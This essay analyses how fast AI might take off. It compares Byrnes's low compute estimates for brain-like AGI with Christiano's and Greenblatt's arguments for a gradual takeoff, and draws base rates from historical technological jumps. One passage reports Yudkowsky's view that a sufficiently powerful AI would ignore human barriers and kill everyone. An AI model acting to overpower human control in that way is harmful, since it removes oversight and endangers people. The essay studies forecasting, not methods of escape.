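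An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that rate, 1,000 of them would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, and renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost $1.4 million. In 2025, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave a price that works out to about half this, and expected it to fall by another 85 percent within five years. Rents rise when chips are scarce, but a startup with $1 billion could afford hundreds of such runs.

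This is the computing power needed for one successful run by people who already know the algorithm. They would first need more for the unsuccessful runs. An estimate based on a lifetime of learning also leaves out evolution, which did vastly more computation to find the rules in the genome. Another reader asked why a forecaster should start from a lifetime rather than something closer to evolution. The commenter answered that both deserve some weight, but evolution deserves less because it was so inefficient.

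### Byrnes's gaming chip

Byrnes thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is too high and estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. He prefers the lower figures for the number of synapses and how often they carry signals, and he thinks one operation per signal is enough, since some of what neurons compute may amount to a few ANDs and ORs.

He then expects the computing power needed to fall by another large factor, maybe a hundred, though he says he isn't justifying that number. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can do so far more slowly by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Simulating neurons would be similarly wasteful if a programmer understood the brain's algorithm and could write it for a chip. Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, but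 in the 1990s people had played its games on 25-megahertz PCs using imitations that were good enough.

He therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a generous upper limit. The RTX 4090, a top gaming chip when he wrote, performs 8.3 × 10¹³. In January 2023 he gave a 75 percent chance that a PC with this chip could run, at human speed, an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, after people spent about three years making the algorithm efficient. He corrected parts of the post in 2024 but kept the estimate.

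Training takes more computation than running the finished system, but Byrnes expects the difference to be much smaller than with LLMs. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested that for AI the same ratio might be several hundred million. Byrnes guesses that an AGI would need only a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10²² FLOP.

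| | Training compute (FLOP) | Rent at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for AGI | 2 × 10²² | $28,000 |
| 30 years of a brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 10²³ | $140,000 |
| 30 years of a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $28 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $700 million |

Byrnes's guess is 50 times lower than the figure from Carlsmith's central estimate. A factor of ten comes from Byrnes's lower estimate of the brain's speed. The remaining factor of five would require the system to learn what an adult knows with about six years' worth of brain computation, or programmers to achieve a small part of Byrnes's hundredfold saving. Neither seems far-fetched. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern also finds it increasingly plausible that people learn with less total computation, as well as less data, than neural networks.

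The claim that a single gaming chip would be enough is harder to defend. At 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, the chip would take more than seven years to perform 2 × 10²² operations. Less precise arithmetic might make it ten times faster, which fits Byrnes's remark that training on one chip could take many months. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks instead. But a commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that gaming chips reach their top speed only on dense matrix multiplication, which processes solid blocks of numbers. Activity in the brain is sparse, with most synapses silent at any moment, and fetching scattered numbers from memory leaves a chip idle much of the time.

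Memory may also be a problem. Byrnes first thought an adult brain stored at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which an RTX 4090 could read through 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. The RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Jacob Cannell, who criticised a draft of the post, thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 chips because of memory.

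Other people's estimates vary even more. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a 1995 home computer. In early 2023 the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit. Byrnes suspects, though, that an oversized LLM could have passed the test those forecasters had in mind. Even Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, finds it conceivable that an AI no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, would outdo human scientists. He notes that programs far smaller than an insect's brain play chess better than any person.

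So a person can expect AGI to need little computing power eventually without expecting a sudden jump. It matters more how much the first AGI will need. Byrnes lists several ways his estimate could be a thousand times too low. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with more chips.

### Thirty person-years

Byrnes expects superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over 0 to 2 years, after the new system first does something that makes people think of AGI. That could be helping with AI research, opening up a huge market or just seeming intelligent. The upper end of his estimate is equivalent to fifteen people working for two years. The estimate doesn't include inventing the system, which he doesn't think will be easy. By his reading, *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research between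 the same two points.

Byrnes's main reason is that he expects intelligence to have a simple core. He also argues that the system, unlike an LLM, couldn't get human understanding by imitation and would have to reach it by itself. So by the time it can use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't, it will have overcome every obstacle to superintelligence that he can think of. Developers could then train it for longer, give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies that pool what they learn.

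A follower of Christiano would reply that developers can use speed, size and copying to make up for the system's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so it would become useful sooner and improve more gradually. Byrnes answers that this would require an obstacle that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he says, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He calls these papers a "neuroscience overhang" because they would become useful all at once when somebody understood the outline of how the brain works.

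One commenter suggested that the brain's method might combine 20 innovations, each hard to discover. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that is very expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker, and they would still need to find the rest. The commenter added that the range of human ability may be so wide that any system takes a long time to cross it.

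Byrnes would repeat that a half-finished system won't do anything LLMs can't, but this makes his claim less bold. The more a system must do before he starts counting the remaining work, the less work can remain, and most of the 20 innovations might already have been made by then. Outsiders who had ignored the earlier research would still be surprised, but specialists would have had years to see it coming.

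The calendar estimate also depends on how long each training run takes. Byrnes expects a system to go from a blank start to adult ability in a couple of weeks. Compressing twenty years into two weeks requires a speed-up of about 500 times, but he mentions only "100+-fold". At exactly 100 times, a run would last ten weeks, and a team could fit only about ten successive runs into two years. He anticipates this objection and argues that nobody would put up with slow runs when they could first spend a few months making the algorithm faster.

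If so little work remains, rivals could do it too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly argues that when an improvement to LLMs is easy to copy, a second laboratory soon catches up with the first. AGI could therefore arrive suddenly without giving one group a lasting lead, unless that group keeps its method secret or its AI acts within weeks.

### Low resistance or growing effort

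In Bostrom's formula, the rate of improvement is the effort applied divided by the resistance to improvement. If both stay fixed, the length of a takeoff is the work divided by the number of workers:

- low resistance: 30 person-years ÷ 15 researchers = 2 years
- great effort: 3 million person-years ÷ 1.5 million researchers = 2 years

The two takeoffs take the same amount of time but would look very different to outsiders. Fifteen researchers could work in one office. A workforce of 1.5 million would consist almost entirely of AIs. Running them would require data centres, and they would probably already have been doing other valuable work for some time.

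Recursive self-improvement makes the effort depend on the AI's own ability. If I is the AI's ability, R is the resistance and c is a constant, then

dI/dt = cI/R

If R is constant, growth is exponential, as Yudkowsky described. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and the AI improves at a steady rate. Growth accelerates if R rises more slowly than I and slows if R rises faster. A self-improving AI can therefore take off even if each improvement is harder to find than the last, though the jump Byrnes describes doesn't require self-improvement.

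Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the feedback loop in AI software is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so AIs that had fully automated AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with no extra chips. The two main obstacles it considers are that a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once and that training each new generation could take months. Forethought thinks these would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion, partly because better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training. Neither obstacle would matter much to Byrnes's researchers if their runs really took ten chips and two weeks.

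### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

The best-known argument against a jump is in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would make economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so the incredibly intelligent AI would arrive in a world that was already changing wildly. Christiano applies this to self-improvement too, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it.

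Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be too fast to count as slow for Bostrom, who used the word for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and called those lasting months or years moderate. AI Impacts also checked Christiano's economic test against history, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. They found this only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this test, the world economy hasn't had a fast takeoff for about 5,000 years.

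In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that slightly worse versions of the system will exist but denies that they will matter much. He argues that a system with 19 of 20 necessary insights needn't have 95 percent of the effect. For example, an hour before Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so, but it was useless as a source of power. Similarly, the Wright brothers' earlier machines weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes. He also suggests that no paper with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas launched a currency with a tenth as many transactions.

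He adds that weaker AI may have little economic effect even when it is useful. An AI that could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly speed up vaccination, because testing and approval cause most of the delay. He expects the economy to grow at its usual rate until an AI becomes powerful enough to ignore such barriers, at which point he expects everyone to die.

Yudkowsky's examples show that Christiano's rule has exceptions, but not that AGI is one of them. A chain reaction has a physical threshold: each fission must cause at least one more on average. Nobody has found a similar threshold in intelligence. LLMs have so far developed as Christiano expected, and companies have invested enormous sums in versions well short of AGI. But the world economy is growing far too slowly to double in four years, so LLMs haven't yet passed his own test.

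Christiano's argument also leaves open how long the slightly worse AI will exist before the better one replaces it. If Byrnes is right about the 30 person-years, the worse AI will exist for two years at most, perhaps only inside one laboratory, which is too short for the economy to double over four years. Christiano's argument requires the last stretch of research to be slow, which he infers from how other technologies have developed.

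### Greenblatt's case

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He gives only about a 30 percent chance that superintelligence will come basically from scaling up LLMs. He expects any new paradigm to start out inefficient and to work first on very large computing clusters, and he thinks it may be combined with LLMs.

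Greenblatt imagines a system that needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already be better than people at some tasks. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that amounts to 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. The overhang that makes Byrnes's scenario possible would therefore also let a rich company build an AGI while the algorithm was still inefficient. Superintelligence on a few chips would come later, after people had improved the algorithm about a thousandfold.

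By Alexander's figures, LLM algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years. To achieve it in two, researchers would need to make the new algorithm about 32 times as efficient each year. Byrnes thinks LLMs are the wrong guide here, because to the extent that their algorithms have improved through many small steps, this is due to their dependence on huge amounts of data and compute. Greenblatt accepts that AIs able to automate AI research might speed up the work, but such AIs would themselves be a very visible warning.

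Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that people do far more experimenting on small clusters than on giant ones. A startup or university group with a promising but unproven method might try to reach human level with the chips it had, rather than rewrite the method to run on thousands. This argument is less convincing now that startups pursuing alternatives to LLMs have raised billions of dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not far short of what Greenblatt's inefficient system would need.

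Greenblatt also thinks developers could combine the new method with imitation. People don't imitate the way LLMs do, but a brain-like system might do better with an extra 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human data. It would then become useful earlier, while its own way of learning was still weak. Byrnes doubts that this combination would help. He thinks a module in someone's brain that made them repeat whatever another person said in the same situation would interfere with their understanding. He expects a hybrid to be no better than an LLM, though he says his claim doesn't cover systems that do nothing new. Greenblatt replies that people do learn by imitation, and that developers only have to find some way to use the data.

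Combining the new method with LLMs could also make the jump bigger. A writer in another online discussion suggests that LLMs already have superhuman knowledge, working memory and speed, and may lack just one ability. The first system to add that ability would have all the others too, so even a crude version might be the most capable mind on Earth. A commenter objected that a poor version of the missing ability should come first and bring only a modest gain, citing reasoning models, which OpenAI had in prototype by November 2023, long before it released one. Combining the new method with LLMs would make the takeoff more gradual if the missing ability comes in degrees, but not if a system either has it or doesn't.

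### How fast Go programs passed people

Byrnes compares the new system to AlphaZero. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more.

Greenblatt examined the published training curve of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Go players have Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player's odds of winning are about 10 to 1. Fifteen hours into one run, the program was rated about 2400, roughly level with the thousandth-best human player. By hour 40 it had reached about 4000, somewhat better than the best human. With that 1,600-point lead, the later version's odds of beating the earlier one would have been about 10,000 to 1.

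Total compute rose less than threefold during those 25 hours. Greenblatt puts the gain at about 1.9 standard deviations of human playing ability, assuming there are 100,000 to a million Go players. At that pace, a tenfold increase in compute would bring about 4 standard deviations. He thinks the curve overstates the pace, because the choice of network size and changes in training settings during a run can make later progress look too fast. A larger network that trained for longer seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. He estimates a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, which means that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman player would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

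In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), he expects less for AI in general, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once AIs match top humans. If that rate held throughout, going from a skilled human level, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman level at 7.5 would take almost 40,000 times as much compute. Starting from Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP, this comes to 8 × 10²⁶, more than Grok 4 took. Superintelligence could still come quickly in that case, but it would need one of the world's largest clusters.

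A training curve also leaves out the research that came before the run. Chess programs were beating some amateurs in the late 1960s, but didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Go programs spent many years within the human range too, and Greenblatt notes that developers got fairly close to the best humans with imitation and hand-written rules. The last stage was much faster. DeepMind rated its program at about 3,100 in October 2015, when it first beat a professional, and at about 5,200 two years later. The 2017 paper has 17 authors. Even if all of them had worked on Go full time for those two years, the total would be about 34 person-years, close to Byrnes's upper figure.

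AlphaGo Zero's total compute is less encouraging for Byrnes. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, several times what he allows for an entire AGI, and it learned only Go. In its longest run it played 29 million games against itself, while a person playing ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. Byrnes's system would have to learn from experience far more efficiently than AlphaGo Zero did.

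Byrnes suggested that LLMs correspond to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, though he called the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt replied that the analogy counts against the basement scenario. If it held, he argued, LLMs would first automate much human work, and a new method running on vast amounts of hardware would then take a year or two to overtake the best people.

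### The odds people give

| Who | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | World output doubles in one year without first doubling over four | about 30% |
| Christiano | Something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario | 10–20% |
| Greenblatt | A small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group builds powerful AI | about 3% |
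| Greenblatt | A sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | about 10% |
| Greenblatt | The same, at any time before AI far beyond human level | about 20% |
| A commenter in another discussion | An algorithmic breakthrough within about a month leads to very powerful AI from well below that level | about 10% |
| The same commenter | Very powerful AI emerges after a change of method, invented within a year, has made progress much faster | about 40% |

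Greenblatt's 3 percent estimate applies to a very narrow event. At peak speed, 32 H100s would perform about 4 × 10²² operations in two weeks, close to the compute that Byrnes expects, but Byrnes allows up to two years. The estimate also assumes that other groups aren't deliberately holding back. Greenblatt says the number isn't very stable and that he would go slightly higher out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely. He counts the huge investments in AI before AGI as evidence against the scenario, but only by a factor of about two, because people who expected a basement breakthrough had made hardly any prediction about investment.

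His 10 percent estimate for a sudden advance covers far more cases. He equates two years of progress with about 400 times as much effective compute. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate the possibility of a sudden advance, and that more chips, more researchers and AIs that help with research all make one more likely.

Greenblatt forecasts that takeoff will last six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, which overlaps with Byrnes's 0 to 2 years. Tom Davidson's model of a gradual takeoff, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, produces a similar forecast. In it, AI goes from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Greenblatt and Davidson expect AI to be doing much of the world's work before superintelligence arrives, whereas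 Byrnes expects the system that becomes superintelligent to have done almost none.

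## How often technologies have advanced in sudden jumps

The odds that Greenblatt and others give for a sudden advance in AI are personal judgements. Another way to estimate the odds is to count how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their trends. AI Impacts did this between 2015 and 2021. Its researchers asked the public for examples and, according to Discover magazine, offered between $50 and $500 for strong ones.

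### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one, they looked for a measure the invention should have affected, such as the pounds of cotton a person could gin in a day, and for historical data on that measure. They dropped many for lack of data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, though the project elsewhere counts 37.

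The rules for converting a jump into years are in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. At each new data point, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been improving until then, usually by treating earlier progress as a straight line or an exponential curve. They worked out how many years of such progress the new point represented, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and has now reached 800:

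- progress since the last point: (800 − 600) ÷ 2 = 100 years' worth
- size of the jump: 100 − 5 = 95 years

They ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". Sparse or noisy data can make an ordinary advance look like a jump, so a researcher also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure surprising. If it was, they called the jump "robust". Because of the subtraction, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then suddenly catches up with its earlier trend scores zero, though people at the time would surely call that a jump.

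Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) counts ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five that caused robust jumps equal to ten to a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier trends were too unclear for these to be strong evidence of jumps. Grace thinks the data contain many small errors, but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three large jumps.

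| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 years |
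| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

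### Seven thousand years of explosives

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from 0.5 to 2. In 1945 the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki reached about 4,500. If earlier progress was exponential, then

- growth per year: ln(2 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0014
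- size of the jump: ln(4,500 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.0014 ≈ 5,500 years

If it was linear, then

- growth per year: (2 − 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0015
- size of the jump: (4,500 − 2) ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 3 million years

The figure of about 7,000 years, from AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, assumes exponential growth. The data run from gunpowder in about 800 to a chemical explosive of 1942. Using those 1,142 years and a value of 2 for the best earlier explosive gives about 6,400 years, while a value of 1.8 gives about 7,000. AI Impacts' general rule is to prefer the exponential in ambiguous cases, and here it also gives a much smaller jump than the alternative. AI Impacts found that the other trends it tried, including an exponential without the early gunpowder, all gave more than 3,000 years. There was certainly a jump, but its size in years depends mostly on the choice of curve.

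Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, explains why nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. Burning hydrogen, the most energetic chemical fuel in Grace's table, yields 142 megajoules per kilogram, while the weakest nuclear source, the decay of tritium, yields over 4,000 times as much. Uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, so a bomb could waste nearly all of it and still release more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive.

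The other reason is that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, so nobody could start with a weak nuclear bomb and improve it. A commenter objected that weak ones exist. The American Davy Crockett could explode with the force of only 10 tons of TNT, but it weighed a few tens of kilograms, so it was still hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The gap in energy therefore seems to explain more of the jump than the critical mass does, and AI Impacts takes the same view.

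They found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. According to an anecdote, the Nagasaki bomb cost about $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 prices. It was as powerful as about 20,000 tons of TNT, so it cost about $16,800 per ton, compared with about $10,400 for actual TNT in the same prices. If the cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, is divided among the nine built by the end of 1946, the figure rises to $111,000 per ton. Most of that money went on factories and on producing the uranium and plutonium, so the atom's enormous energy was expensive to extract. American plans from 2013 work out at about $400 per ton, which suggests that nuclear explosives became cheap only later.

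This comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, and AI Impacts had no long series of prices from which to calculate a trend. Still, it weakens the bomb as a counterexample to Christiano, whose argument for gradual progress is about what people will pay for. AI Impacts note that some theories of this kind predict smooth progress in value for money much more strongly than in power per kilogram. The price did not make the bomb less alarming in 1945, because one aeroplane could now destroy a city and a government at war was willing to pay for that.

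### Flight, missiles and superconductors

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, even though aeroplanes had been getting faster gradually. Passenger ships had held the record for about eighty years, improving it a little at a time, until John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across that June in a modified bomber. They took around 16 hours and went about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already do about 30 miles an hour in 1903. Grace calculates that if it could have kept up that speed across an ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing takes a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes could fly that far, they had been getting faster for sixteen years, and all of that progress showed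 up in the record at once.

The intercontinental missile also had to reach a certain range, but in its case the range itself required a high speed. In August 1957 the Soviet R-7 cut the minimum time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. For most of its flight such a missile coasts, like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a stone thrown at the best angle with horizontal speed u lands at a distance d = 2u²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 1,600 miles (2,600 kilometres) across the Atlantic,

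u = √(gd/2) = √(9.8 × 2,600,000 ÷ 2) ≈ 3,600 metres per second, or about 6,900 knots

The fastest ocean crossing by an aircraft in the records used for AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* was at 288 knots. A missile slower than 2,314 knots would have been less than a century ahead of the trend, but it would have landed within 300 kilometres of its launch site. The first missile to cross the ocean was therefore bound to be at least a century ahead. Grace points out that people could have predicted this, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and simple physics gave the speed a rocket would have once it could fly that far. The Soviet designers knew roughly what to expect, since they had originally planned for 13,000 knots.

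Superconductors improved suddenly in the 1980s, when experts had a theoretical reason not to expect it. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, which for mercury, the first one found, is 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Between 1911 and the mid-1980s, the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. A theory published in 1957 seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and in 1987 a related one did so at over 90 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain of about 60 kelvin would have taken nearly 150 years, close to AI Impacts' figure of 140.

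The 1986 superconductor discovery shocked physicists because ceramics were such an unlikely material. But it raised the temperature record only slightly, and AI Impacts doesn't count it as a robust jump. The big jump came the following year, when researchers already knew where to look. Specialists therefore had some months of warning, but only if they recognised the small increase as the start of something new. After that the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times as fast as before.

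Byrnes's scenario partly resembles each of these cases. A new kind of AI might improve for years on toy problems without affecting any measure that LLM developers follow, as aeroplanes did before 1919. Its first real success might look unremarkable to everyone but specialists, as in 1986. The missile is the least similar case, because forecasters knew what it would be able to do when it arrived, whereas nobody has an equation for the ability of the first brain-like AGI.

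### What the large jumps had in common

The jumps tended to come in measures that were not anyone's main goal. The 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less clear ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. None of the six measures of how well a product did its main job had a large jump. The three measures of value for money had no jumps, although AI Impacts had poor data for those.

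A likely reason for such jumps is that one determined person can greatly improve a measure that nobody has been pushing to its limit. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that large was a good idea. Its owners never filled the holds, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians. It fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. By contrast, the speed record for crossing the Atlantic rose in small steps while shipping companies competed openly for it. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that attention makes progress smoother.

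AGI looks unlikely to arrive in a sudden jump, because the ability to do intellectual work is the main thing AI companies sell and they are trying as hard as they can to improve it. But that effort does little to prevent a jump if, as Byrnes thinks, most of it goes into the wrong method. Generations of chemists made stronger explosives for armies, which had wanted them for centuries, but none of that work led towards splitting uranium.

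Six of the ten large jumps came from a new kind of technology replacing an old one: both telegraphs, the aeroplane, the missile, the atomic bomb and the ceramic superconductor. Brain-like AGI would also be a new kind of technology. However, most new kinds of technology don't cause jumps. A new method often starts out roughly as good as the old one and then improves faster. The first jet-propelled cars to break the land speed record did so by a small margin, but the record then rose by 164 miles an hour each year instead of 1.8. Penicillin caused no visible sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because the previous drug already worked, though it was very unpleasant to take.

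Grace thinks such a change of pace may be the feature that matters most. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. Grace made only a quick check, but if the pattern is real, people who have just seen a jump should expect more fast progress. Whether it follows seems to depend on what caused the jump. Superconductors kept improving because researchers had a whole new family of materials to explore. After the Egyptians stopped building great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. If a company got a jump in AI only by spending ten times as much as its rivals, progress might stall afterward, as it did with the pyramids. A new learning algorithm would be more like the superconductors, because it would leave many easy improvements to make.

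### From the cases to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. Averaged over the trends, such jumps came at a rate of 0.001 a year. If AI were a typical member of this set, its chance of a large jump over the next 25 years, the longest wait that Byrnes guesses for AGI, would be

1 − 0.999²⁵ ≈ 2.5 percent

Large jumps were rare, but they still account for about 14 percent of all the progress in the average trend.

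The main problem with these figures is that AI Impacts went looking for jumps, and it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. A commenter who worked on the investigation explains that the 32 percent is the share of already promising candidates that were confirmed as jumps when studied.

Nuño Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged that 19 had jumped at some point and that 12 of those jumps were big, which is 24 percent of the 50. He guessed that a third of the 12 would turn out to be large and robust if someone studied them as carefully as AI Impacts had. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to 10 percent.

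He then looked at timing. Leaving out printing, the technologies with big jumps had their first one an average of 88 years after they began, or after 1750 if they were older. This is roughly a 1 percent chance a year for a technology that is going to jump at all. Multiplying the two gives

10% × 1% = 0.1 percent a year

Sempere's figure matches AI Impacts' rate partly by luck. His depends on his guess of one third, and theirs comes from trends chosen because they might contain jumps. Both calculations also use a constant risk over time, though nearly all of the large jumps came after 1800. About 0.1 percent a year is a reasonable starting point, but the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

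For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30 percent chance of ever having a large jump and, if so, a 2 percent chance each year. Over 25 years this comes to

30% × (1 − 0.98²⁵) ≈ 12 percent

Sempere says he adjusted the numbers by feel, and that they might change a lot if he thought about it longer. The historical data support the 2.5 percent, and the rest of the 12 percent comes from his opinions about AI.

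### Why the base rate may mislead

AI Impacts' method can miss jumps as well as overcount them. AI Impacts needed at least two earlier data points to measure a jump, and deliberately excluded measures that start from zero. This removes trivial cases, such as the first scooter of a new brand, which takes the number of such scooters from zero to one and would count as infinitely many years of progress. But it could also remove Byrnes's own test of AGI, "companies founded and run entirely by an AI", which might go from zero to one. AI Impacts' reply to the "starting high" argument, that anything important would also affect older measures, applies here too. The first telegraph and the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic support this, since each immediately broke a record held by ships. But both records jumped, so the reply shows only that the method could detect such an arrival, not that the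 arrival would be gradual.

Requiring robustness also excludes some events that most people would call revolutionary. Printing sharply reduced the price of books, but the switch from parchment to paper not long before had apparently done the same, so AI Impacts could not say that printing broke the trend. Sempere thinks too much depends on the word "robust" here.

More basically, an event can be a jump by one measure and not by another. The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump also depends on which past trend is extended. Royal Navy ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if Grace extends that curve instead of an ordinary exponential, the *Great Eastern*'s lead shrinks from 400 years to 11 or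 13.

One commenter on Sempere's post concludes that the distinction between sudden and gradual progress is nearly useless, because with enough hindsight and variables, someone can always find a smooth trend. The commenter prefers to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, and wonders how gradual the progress of large ships seemed to the Aztecs. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander similarly imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress hasn't changed. Sempere replies to the commenter that he wasn't looking for smooth trends. For example, he counted radar as a jump, even though engineers improved it in several steps, because it came fast enough to ruin the German submarine campaign.

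Counting in years creates a further problem for anyone who applies these results to AI. Nuclear weapons improved on the best chemical explosive about 2,250-fold, and this was thousands of years of progress because explosives had been improving by about 0.1 percent a year. At the recent pace of LLM algorithms, a threefold gain each year, a sudden 2,250-fold improvement would be

ln(2,250) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 7 years of progress

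Greenblatt's forecast of a sudden advance amounts to a jump of about two years. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, so its historical data provide almost no information about how common such small jumps are. To make a large jump by its definition, an algorithm would have to improve by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. But in a field moving this fast, even a two-year jump could be enough to surprise the world. The same event might be a far larger jump in a measure that grows more slowly. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, so if AGI suddenly multiplied it by ten, that would be a jump of 78 years.

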